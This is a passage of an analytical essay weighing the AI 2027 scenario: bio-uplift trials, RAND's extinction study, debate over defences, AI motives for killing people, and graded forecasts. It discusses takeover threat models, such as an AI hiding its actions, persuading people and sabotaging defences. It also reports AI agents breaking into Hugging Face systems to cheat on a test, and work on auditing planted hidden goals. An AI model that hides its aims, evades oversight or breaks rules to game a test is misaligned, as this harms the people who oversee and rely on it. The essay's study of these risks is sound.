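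The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

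That is a difference of one person, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But nobody in the trial had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even a participant who completed every task would still have been far from producing a weapon.

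Novices seemed to get worse answers with the models' help than the models could produce alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a written test of laboratory troubleshooting on which leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. Joe Torres, who worked on the laboratory trial, said that the AIs in it would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", which a novice has no way of noticing.

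*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and also finds a lot of wrong advice in them. It reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The trial therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve, though better advice doesn't guarantee better results in the laboratory. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

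AI developers' own assessments have also become less reassuring. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers the related Mythos 5, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It also treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For the weaker Sonnet 5, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

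MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's public evidence that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also falls short of CB-2. As applied here, a model meets that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of extremely specialised experts. MCNAIR found that the verdict depends on tests that take a lot of human work, and knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026.

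OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three versions of the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk. The label doesn't mean OpenAI found that they could help a novice cause severe harm. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same label in 2025, the *GPT-5* system card said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precaution.

The trial of novices provides no evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists, who may be the greater worry. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. These weren't necessarily weapons programmes, because research that could support a weapon often has an innocent purpose too.

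OpenAI has also started to test what its models can do alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. This is closer to what the AIs in the stories do, although a simulated workflow involves no physical work.

### Could an AI finish the job?

RAND published a study of extinction by AI in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for a counterexample in three dangers that many people already consider existential, and asked whether an AI could use them to cause extinction, not whether it would try.

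| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | RAND found no plausible way | People are too numerous and live too far apart |
| Engineered pathogens | RAND couldn't rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Heating the planet with very potent greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | The AI would have to hide an enormous manufacturing effort |

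Vermeer concludes that each of these would be "immensely challenging to carry out" and that none could happen by accident. The greenhouse gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling them a true extinction threat, but also as saying that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing it. People could presumably cause it without AI. The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small group of survivors would be vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

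RAND's standard, human extinction, is much stricter than the one most readers have in mind. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A war that killed nine people in ten would therefore fall short of the standard. That distinction matters a great deal to anyone mainly concerned with humanity's long-term future, but much less to the people who would die. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons leaves open whether an AI could use them to kill most people.

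The study also identifies four things that an AI would need:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to persuade people to help and to keep its actions hidden
- the ability to keep operating without people

RAND thinks the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has all of them in mid-2030, or nearly so. It wants people out of the way, runs the factories and drones, and has the trust of both governments, and robots can maintain its datacentres. Someone could therefore accept RAND's whole analysis and still find the scenario's ending coherent. Vermeer himself thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

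The first requirement, that the AI have extinction as a goal, may be too strict. Consensus-1 kills people only to make room for factories, and an AI could destroy our habitat by building over it, as Bostrom suggested, without aiming for extinction. RAND's conclusion that extinction can't happen by accident applies only to the three routes it studied, which didn't include this one.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It describes the study as an attempt to look inside the mind of a superintelligence. That is partly unfair. RAND mostly asked what killing everyone would physically require, and the number of people on Earth is the same for a clever attacker as for a stupid one. But three researchers who examine three routes can't show that no other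 route exists. (A commenter on the Observatory's reply pointed out that it could have offered one.)

The Observatory's better objection is that an AI would take control first and wouldn't need to kill many people to do it. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI was in charge, it could kill the remaining people by any method and take as long as it liked.

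*AI 2027* works this way, and RAND's calculations largely leave out this route because they start with a world that can still resist. The Dutch example is also limited, because Germany had an army ready to occupy the country, and bombs alone can't run a government. An AI would need robots or willing people to occupy and govern a country. The argument therefore suggests that a takeover could require few deaths, but not that it would require little of the other things on RAND's list.

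### Would the defenders stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin sets aside the arguments about dates and about whether AI would be hostile, and focuses on whether it could kill nearly everyone. He objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in our buildings.

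Buterin gives rough numbers for an airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut its spread by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, the average would fall to 15/18, which is less than one, so the disease would die out.

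These factors are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If the tests failed to recognise the infection, the other measures would reduce transmission only by a factor of 6, so each patient would infect 2.5 others and the disease would continue to spread. Buterin also wants sensors that can detect viruses nobody has seen before, which could help with this problem, but his plan still needs most of its parts to work.

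In his view, the defences don't have to save everyone. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. This fits Lifland's explanation of why Consensus-1 waits until it is extremely sure it can manage without people. But an AI willing to wait could use the time to quietly weaken the defences.

Buterin says his plan works only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once, and it doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He is optimistic about defending against hacking. If millions of superintelligent AIs can't write secure software, he says, then perhaps superintelligence isn't as powerful as AI 2027 suggests. To counter persuasion, he proposes giving people their own AIs that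 are loyal to them.

Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, nobody finds out how to make an AI loyal to people, and the second-strongest AI is misaligned too. The published story doesn't explain what happens to other companies, but he imagines that OpenBrain and DeepCent buy, join or crush them in 2028. Almost all new technology then comes from AIs working towards their own goals. These AIs can cure diseases and still neglect the particular defences that would stop the AIs themselves.

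He also thought that surviving a sudden strike wouldn't be enough. Even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would then have to defeat a robot army produced by the American and Chinese economies.

But he conceded that a friendly AI could prepare for any particular weapon in time, and that later arrival dates would help the defenders. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. He doubted, though, that any of them would have a trustworthy AI, because making one would probably set a company back by more than three months.

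The takeoff researcher Tom Davidson was more optimistic. In the comments, he argued that a six-month lead might not matter when both an AI takeover and physical defences take years. He also thought an AI might give itself away by failing to build defences. OpenBrain's employees could ask it for its 50 best ideas, ask human experts for theirs, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one.

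Kokotajlo answered that they would struggle to tell sabotage from an honest difference in priorities. Outside experts could list ten ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, but few people would take it as proof of a plot if OpenAI were doing none of them. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that united pressure from OpenBrain's whole staff would be much harder to resist. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be "a different situation".

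Yudkowsky doubted that people would build the defences even if nothing stopped them. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. There has been some progress on biological defences since then, though it is still very far from sensors in every building. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra describes a strategy with several layers of protection.

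Buterin is right that the ending requires both a superintelligence and the absence of any comparably capable AI loyal to people. Kokotajlo's reply makes the story consistent, but it means Consensus-1 wins easily in 2030 because in 2028 the plot removed everyone who could have opposed it. The reply also barely explores a world with several closely matched companies. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write that scenario and predicted that he would run into problems, such as explaining who builds the loyal AIs and when.

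Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both think it is dangerous to rely on a single leading AI and hope it turns out well. Buterin wants powerful AI to be widely available so that nobody gets too far ahead, while Kokotajlo prefers an international agreement. Buterin's approach makes misuse harder to prevent, because an AI that anyone can use for defence is also available to terrorists.

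### Why would an AI want people dead?

An AI might kill people because they threaten it or because they are in its way. The threat is greatest while people can still switch it off, attack its datacentres or build a rival, and this is when Clymer's U3 kills most of them. In *AI 2027*, people have been unable to stop Consensus-1 for over two years by the time it kills them. *AI 2027* therefore relies on the weaker reason, that Consensus-1 finds people "too much of an impediment" to its expansion.

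A rough calculation supports Lifland's point that keeping people alive would take few resources. An economy that doubles every year grows from covering half the available land to covering all of it in one year, so if Consensus-1 left people half the land, it would have to expand into space only about a year sooner. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build solar panels throughout the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving people the whole planet.

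Even if sparing us took few resources, the AI would have to care about people at least slightly to do it. Builders don't usually move a road to save an anthill, even if the detour would be short. But if the AI gave our survival a millionth of the weight it gave everything else, it should still be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on us. AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a trace of concern for people isn't far-fetched.

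But even a small danger from people could outweigh an AI's slight concern for them. Suppose that people, if left alone, had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that took everything from the AI. The AI's expected loss from that risk would be over a thousand times greater than its loss from giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth. It could disarm and monitor people instead of killing them, which would be unpleasant for us but survivable.

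An AI might also care about people in a way that does them little good. Consensus-1 keeps copies of its victims' brains, and U3 looks after the few survivors of its own plague. Slight concern for people may be enough to prevent extinction but not mass death.

People could also try to make a deal with one of the AIs. A commenter on Buterin's essay suggested that a misaligned AI with two rivals might prefer to help people in return for 80% of all future resources rather than split them three ways with the other AIs. Even if the three AIs were certain to win together, the AI would expect to get more from the deal with people if that deal had more than about a 42% chance of success, since 42% of 80% is about a third.

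Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objected that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was honest. Davidson thought people had one advantage, because they can make promises through laws and courts, while AIs that plan a coup show each other that they break promises. Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't make a credible offer of a large share even if that would save them. People would also have to make the deal early, because by 2030 in the story they have nothing left that Consensus-1 needs.

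There is no direct evidence that any AI has had a motive to kill nearly everyone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to cheat on a test.

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill nearly everyone are mostly guesses, including the roughly even odds that many of *AI 2027*'s authors gave of a misaligned AI killing everyone. In "My views on 'doom'" (2023), Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, which implies about even odds that a takeover would kill most people. He gave another 9%, nearly as much, to most people dying for other reasons around the time that powerful AI arrived, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.

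## How have the dated predictions fared so far?

Daniel Kokotajlo published his first scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It covers each year from 2022 to 2026, so almost all of it can now be checked. *AI 2027* lists four of the earlier scenario's successes: chain-of-thought (AI that writes out its reasoning before it answers), inference scaling (getting better answers by using more computing power per question), sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million.

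In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists some of Kokotajlo's wrong predictions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen, and a post in the newsletter Second Thoughts quotes his admission that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

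The export controls are on both lists because Kokotajlo was right that they would come but wrong about the date by about a year and a half. Whether that counts as a correct prediction depends on how much the date matters. In both dated misses, things happened sooner than he predicted, which doesn't fit the idea that he always expects things too early.

Alexander worked with Kokotajlo, and Kokotajlo evaluates his own predictions in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is therefore more useful, because in it a reader scores 35 predictions for the first three years.

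| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, which is an adding mistake.)

The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the last. Overall, 54% were fully correct. The State of AI Report, an annual review that includes about ten predictions for the following year, counts 33 of its 69 predictions as correct, or 48%. Kokotajlo did slightly better while looking further ahead, but his predictions may have been easier. His record is also hard to judge because he didn't give a probability for each prediction in 2021.

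### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared 15 numerical predictions with what had happened. It gave each one a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the story came out in early April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June. The increase took six or seven months instead of two or three, so it happened at between 0.3 and 0.5 times the story's pace. Eli Lifland later gave the grade as 44% in the comments on Second Thoughts.

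Here are some of the other results:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The average depends on how the authors combine the grades. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave between 58% and 66%, summarised as roughly 65%. They had a good reason to do this, since they cared more about what AI could do than about how many chips it ran on, and it lowered their own score.

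Even the coding prediction can be graded in more than one way. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same AI, Claude Opus 4.1, a score of 80% instead of 74.5%, lists a newer one at 82% at the end of September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The test was also faulty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions. An AI that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the predicted 85% may have been harder to reach than it appeared.

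METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph they had published. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 seems the fairer grade for the authors' public forecast.

The worst grade, a pace of 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland objected when Second Thoughts repeated this figure, because it came mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting point. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, so the authors concluded that AI had been helping less at the start of the story than they had thought.

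Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters had believed AI made research 20% faster in April 2025 and would make it 40% faster by December. They then learn that the April figure was really 2%, and they estimate 23% for December. The speed-up has grown by 21 points, close to the 20 they predicted. But measured from the old April figure of 20%, it has grown by only 3 points, which is 15% of the predicted pace.

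AI Futures Project says this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. That does explain why the number is so low. But the authors did overestimate how much AI was helping researchers, and the intelligence explosion in their story depends on that help.

### From 65% to between 70% and 90%

By August 2026, the authors had raised their estimate. AI Futures Project's update that month says events are moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's speed, and Kokotajlo uses 75% in his own reasoning.

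Part of the increase is real, since revenue and valuations had grown quickly. But the authors also removed old predictions from the calculation, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. Removing them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it also excluded the coding-test prediction that had missed. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show how much progress has sped up.

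The authors say their biggest error was their prediction about public interest in AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but they think AI is clearly on people's minds more than it was a year ago, and they wonder whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but a forecaster can say this about almost any failed prediction, so it matters to choose the measure carefully beforehand.

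They also convert the pace into dates. The story starts in April 2025 (2025.25), and they take its date for the full automation of coding to be the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the story's speed, full automation would take 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 2.92 years and arrive in early 2028.

This assumes AI keeps falling behind the story at the same rate. In February, the same method put the jump from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

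### What about 2026?

The revenue prediction is the easiest to misjudge, because annual revenue can be confused with run rate. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion during 2026. Companies usually report a run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company is growing quickly, its run rate at the end of a year is much higher than its revenue for that year. OpenBrain's run rate in the story is $55 billion at the end of 2026, according to AI Futures Project.

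Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's annual run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the source is right, a real company passed the $55 billion figure about five months early. The annual revenue figure of $35 billion is probably too low as well. Even if Anthropic's run rate stayed at $65 billion after July, it would bring in about $27 billion from August to December, so it would need only $8 billion from the first seven months to reach $35 billion.

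Valuations have so far fallen short of the story, in which the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, reported that OpenAI hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would still have to rise by almost 80% to match.

*AI 2027* predicts $1 trillion in global AI capital spending, which its label describes as the cost of owning all the computing power in use, not one year's spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), after spending about $410 billion in 2025. That two-year total of more than $1.1 trillion includes equipment that isn't running yet and spending on things other than AI, but leaves out every other company. So $1 trillion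 is plausible, but these figures can't confirm it.

In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. The evidence AI Futures Project collects is mostly about coding, which is only part of research. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in an April survey, and Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2. Doubling the speed of coding speeds up research by much less than that, so 1.5 was probably too high for early 2026, but nobody has measured the effect on algorithmic progress directly.

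The story also includes a 10,000-person protest against AI, held in Washington in late 2026. This could still happen by the end of December. A decent crowd estimate would be enough to score the prediction, but the result would be very weak evidence about whether AI will become misaligned.

A more important miss is the story's prediction that in mid-2026 China would start to nationalise its AI research and direct most new chips to one huge site. The authors concede that this section "seems more of a miss", since they would probably have heard about it if it had happened. In March, traders on the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave nationalisation a 9% chance. The story was closer on the gap between the best American and Chinese AIs, which it put at six months and which is about seven.

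*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), by someone with no connection to the scenario's authors, followed 53 predictions from AI 2027. By April 2026, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track and 4 were behind. The other 22 were still emerging or impossible to test. Overall, 51% of the predictions were at least on track, or 87% of those with a clear verdict.

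Hacking is the tracker's clearest example of a prediction that came true early. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself, about a year before Agent-2 does something similar in the story. The tracker describes this as risks arriving before capabilities, but hacking is a capability, so a simpler explanation is that AI improved faster at hacking than at some of the other things the authors predicted.

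### How did other forecasters do?

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of whom worked or studied in the field, predicted how AI would change during 2025. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as extinction.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
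|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

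Like Kokotajlo's team, the survey's respondents overestimated both coding test scores and public concern. Their revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar risks to "High", which it did. Epoch counts the forecast as underestimating the danger. But OpenAI gave GPT-5 that rating as a precaution, so the forecasters may have misjudged how the company would act more than how dangerous the AI would be.

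People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Someone can be right about next year's test scores and wrong about what they lead to, so one good year doesn't tell us which group to believe about 2030. (The review wasn't fully independent, because AI Futures Project helped to write it.)

Sceptics have made dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027, AI won't outperform most programmers or AI researchers, won't substantially speed up software projects, and won't have taken many jobs outside a few fields. One *AI 2027* author replied in *My AI predictions for 2027* that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, because AI progress in the story was much faster than he expected. If the sceptic is right, this will count heavily against the story but less against that author.

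One prediction on the sceptic's list, that AI still won't generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", already looks doubtful. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Some of the results may contain errors, and the sceptic could argue about which are important, but it would be hard to call them all accidents.

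Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. It also tries to define "powerful AI" precisely enough that Anthropic's prediction could be shown to be wrong.

Cautious forecasts have failed as well. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the author had found one about time horizons clearly too low. The author also decided that another, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had failed, but then looked again and found the case more ambiguous.

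### Grading what is easy to grade

Many of the claims in *AI 2027* have no numbers, and AI Futures Project judges most of these to be on pace. It admits that one long passage, about how companies train AI to follow rules, was already true when the story came out. *AI 2027* also predicted that AIs would no longer do anything as alarming as they had in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded incidents that users deliberately provoked, and this one was partly provoked, so AI Futures Project couldn't decide whether it counted.

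The authors graded their own predictions. They published a spreadsheet of the numerical grades, so others can check those, and they graded themselves harshly on some items. It is harder to correct for the fact that only some predictions could be graded. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried hardest to be right about the most important points, such as the timeline, misalignment and the government's involvement, and filled in many details that they knew were unlikely. Most of the numerical predictions are about computing power, revenue and test scores. None of the 15 graded in February measured whether an AI had goals of its own. For 2025 and 2026 the authors mostly extended existing trends, and the story doesn't depart sharply from them until 2027.

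## How can a catastrophe scenario be turned into claims that could prove false?

Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens is a poor way to test a scenario. If an AI killed everyone in 2030, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast, and a peaceful 2030 would be only weak evidence against a forecast that gave the catastrophe a 5% chance.

*AI 2027* is harder to test than most forecasts because it predicts that the years before the attack will be reassuring. By 2028 in the story, AI safety researchers have become "the butt of jokes" after predicting one disaster after another that never came. In 2029, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery. Someone who thinks AI is harmless would also predict a calm 2029, so a calm 2029 can't settle the argument.

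The story predicts an unusual calm. By 2029 most people's jobs have become a charade, and the special economic zones are so crowded with robots that governments create more zones. If 2029 is peaceful and the economy grows by 3%, the story is wrong. The ending is hard to test, but it depends on a series of earlier events, and people can check most of those.

### From a story to a list of predictions

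1. List the links, meaning the things that must happen for the story to reach its ending.
2. Rewrite each link as something people could observe, with a threshold, a date and a judge.
3. Give each link a probability, assuming that the earlier links have held.
4. Ask people who doubt the story for their own probabilities.
5. Concentrate on the indicators about which the two sides differ most.

The second step takes the most work. The claim "The government comes to depend on AI" is too vague to test, because it could describe almost any year from now on. A testable version is "By mid-2028, officials accept at least 95% of the leading AI's recommendations on major decisions, according to a government auditor." The 95% threshold is arbitrary, but that does little harm as long as everyone agrees on it beforehand.

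A claim's deadline can be a calendar date or a set time after an earlier event. "Superintelligence by December 2027" will prove false if companies don't automate coding until 2029, even if superintelligence follows nine months later. "Superintelligence within a year of automated coding" tests the idea of a sudden jump separately from the timetable. The second claim still needs a final calendar date, because without one it can't prove false unless coding is automated.

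To see how the last two steps work, suppose a believer gives government deference a 70% chance once superintelligence exists, and a sceptic gives it 10%. Both think that a government that deferred to the AI would have a 50% chance of ending up with a robot economy. They could argue about robots for years without affecting their disagreement, which is about politics. (These numbers are invented.)

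A sceptic may also think the list itself is wrong. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests taking another person's model and putting your own probabilities on it, but adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently. Someone who expects electricity shortages to stop the robot economy won't find a question about them in a list written by people who never worried about shortages. It would be better for each side to write a list and put probabilities on the other's.

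In January 2026, AI Futures Project invited outsiders to predict that year's test scores, revenues, and public opinion, as well as how much AI would speed up work. This was a good start on the fourth step, but the predictions covered only the beginning of the scenario.

### The race ending, link by link

The table applies the second step to the race ending. Most of the dates come from *AI 2027*, but the thresholds and judges are suggestions.

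| Link | What would count | Possible judge | Reading in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | By March 2027, AI does any coding task in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply | Outside testers working inside the company | Not yet, and METR's tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task within a year of automated coding | A panel chosen by both sides | The clock hasn't started |
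| Undetected misalignment | When coding is automated, auditors still miss most of the hidden goals that researchers plant in test models | The researchers who planted them | Agents acted without authorisation in July, but people found out |
| Government deference | By mid-2028, officials accept at least 95% of the AI's recommendations on major decisions | A government auditor | No comparable figure, and senators are still arguing about how to control AI agents |
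| Robots | By the end of 2028, factories make a million general-purpose robots a month | Industry statistics | Far below |
| No rival AI | By the end of 2029, the United States and China replace their leading AIs with one shared system | Inspectors from both countries | No sign of it |
| Economy without people | By mid-2030, a network of mines, factories and power stations runs and repairs itself for six months with no human workers | Independent inspectors | Nothing close |
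| Mass killing | By the end of 2030, an AI kills more than half of humanity | Survivors, if there are any | No direct test in advance |

The robot link looks like the easiest to judge, though the verdict depends on what counts as a robot. Companies worldwide have recently installed roughly half a million industrial robots a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and a million a month would be about 24 times as many. But companies already sell more than a million robot vacuum cleaners a month, so without the words "general-purpose", someone could claim that the prediction had come true years early.

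Automated coding poses a different problem because AI Futures Project has two conflicting models of how long a coding task AI could complete, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 if events kept pace with the story. The original model gives about three working weeks, and the newer one gives about a year. If the measured figure turned out to be three months, AI would be well ahead of the story by the original model and well behind it by the newer one. AI Futures Project needs to say which model counts before anyone measures the result.

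Claims about undetected misalignment are even harder to check, because nobody can observe misalignment that has gone undetected. The closest thing to a current measurement is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems to cheat on a test.

This is good evidence that a leading developer can't yet reliably keep its agents within their limits, but much weaker evidence that an AI would spend years working towards goals of its own. An agent that will break rules for a better score is different from Agent-4, whose goal is lasting influence, although the story suggests that training the first kind could produce the second.

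People also discovered what the agents had done, which counts somewhat against the claim that misalignment will go unnoticed. Someone who accepts the scenario could answer that a more capable AI would hide better. That may be true, but the claim could never prove false if it were supported whether or not the AI got caught. Before the next incident, both sides should decide what would count as evidence for or against it.

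The planted goals in the table are one way around this. Researchers train a model to deceive people, then test whether auditors who don't know what it was trained to do can find out. In *AI 2027*, experiments with such models show OpenBrain that it might be unable to detect or remove misalignment, but they don't show that Agent-4 is misaligned. The link would be more plausible if auditors usually failed. Frequent success would be reassuring, though a planted goal might be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

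AI 2027 also names an observation that would count against its scenario. In the story, OpenBrain gives its AI a way of thinking in March 2027 that people can't read. AI 2027 says the first AIs to automate research might instead still reason in mostly honest English. That would make misalignment much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Outside testers could check whether these AIs reason in honest English if companies let them see the reasoning.

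The easiest way to save a scenario from failure is to push back its dates. AI Futures Project describes its method as writing a detailed scenario, waiting, checking whether events are on track or going somewhere else entirely, and then adjusting the expected speed. That is a sensible way to revise a date, but if writers can always slow the timeline, their scenario can never be proved wrong. They should therefore also name a pace, perhaps 30% of the predicted one, at which they would give the scenario up.

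### How much should an indicator change anyone's mind?

An indicator is useful if it is much likelier when the story is on course than when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the change:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

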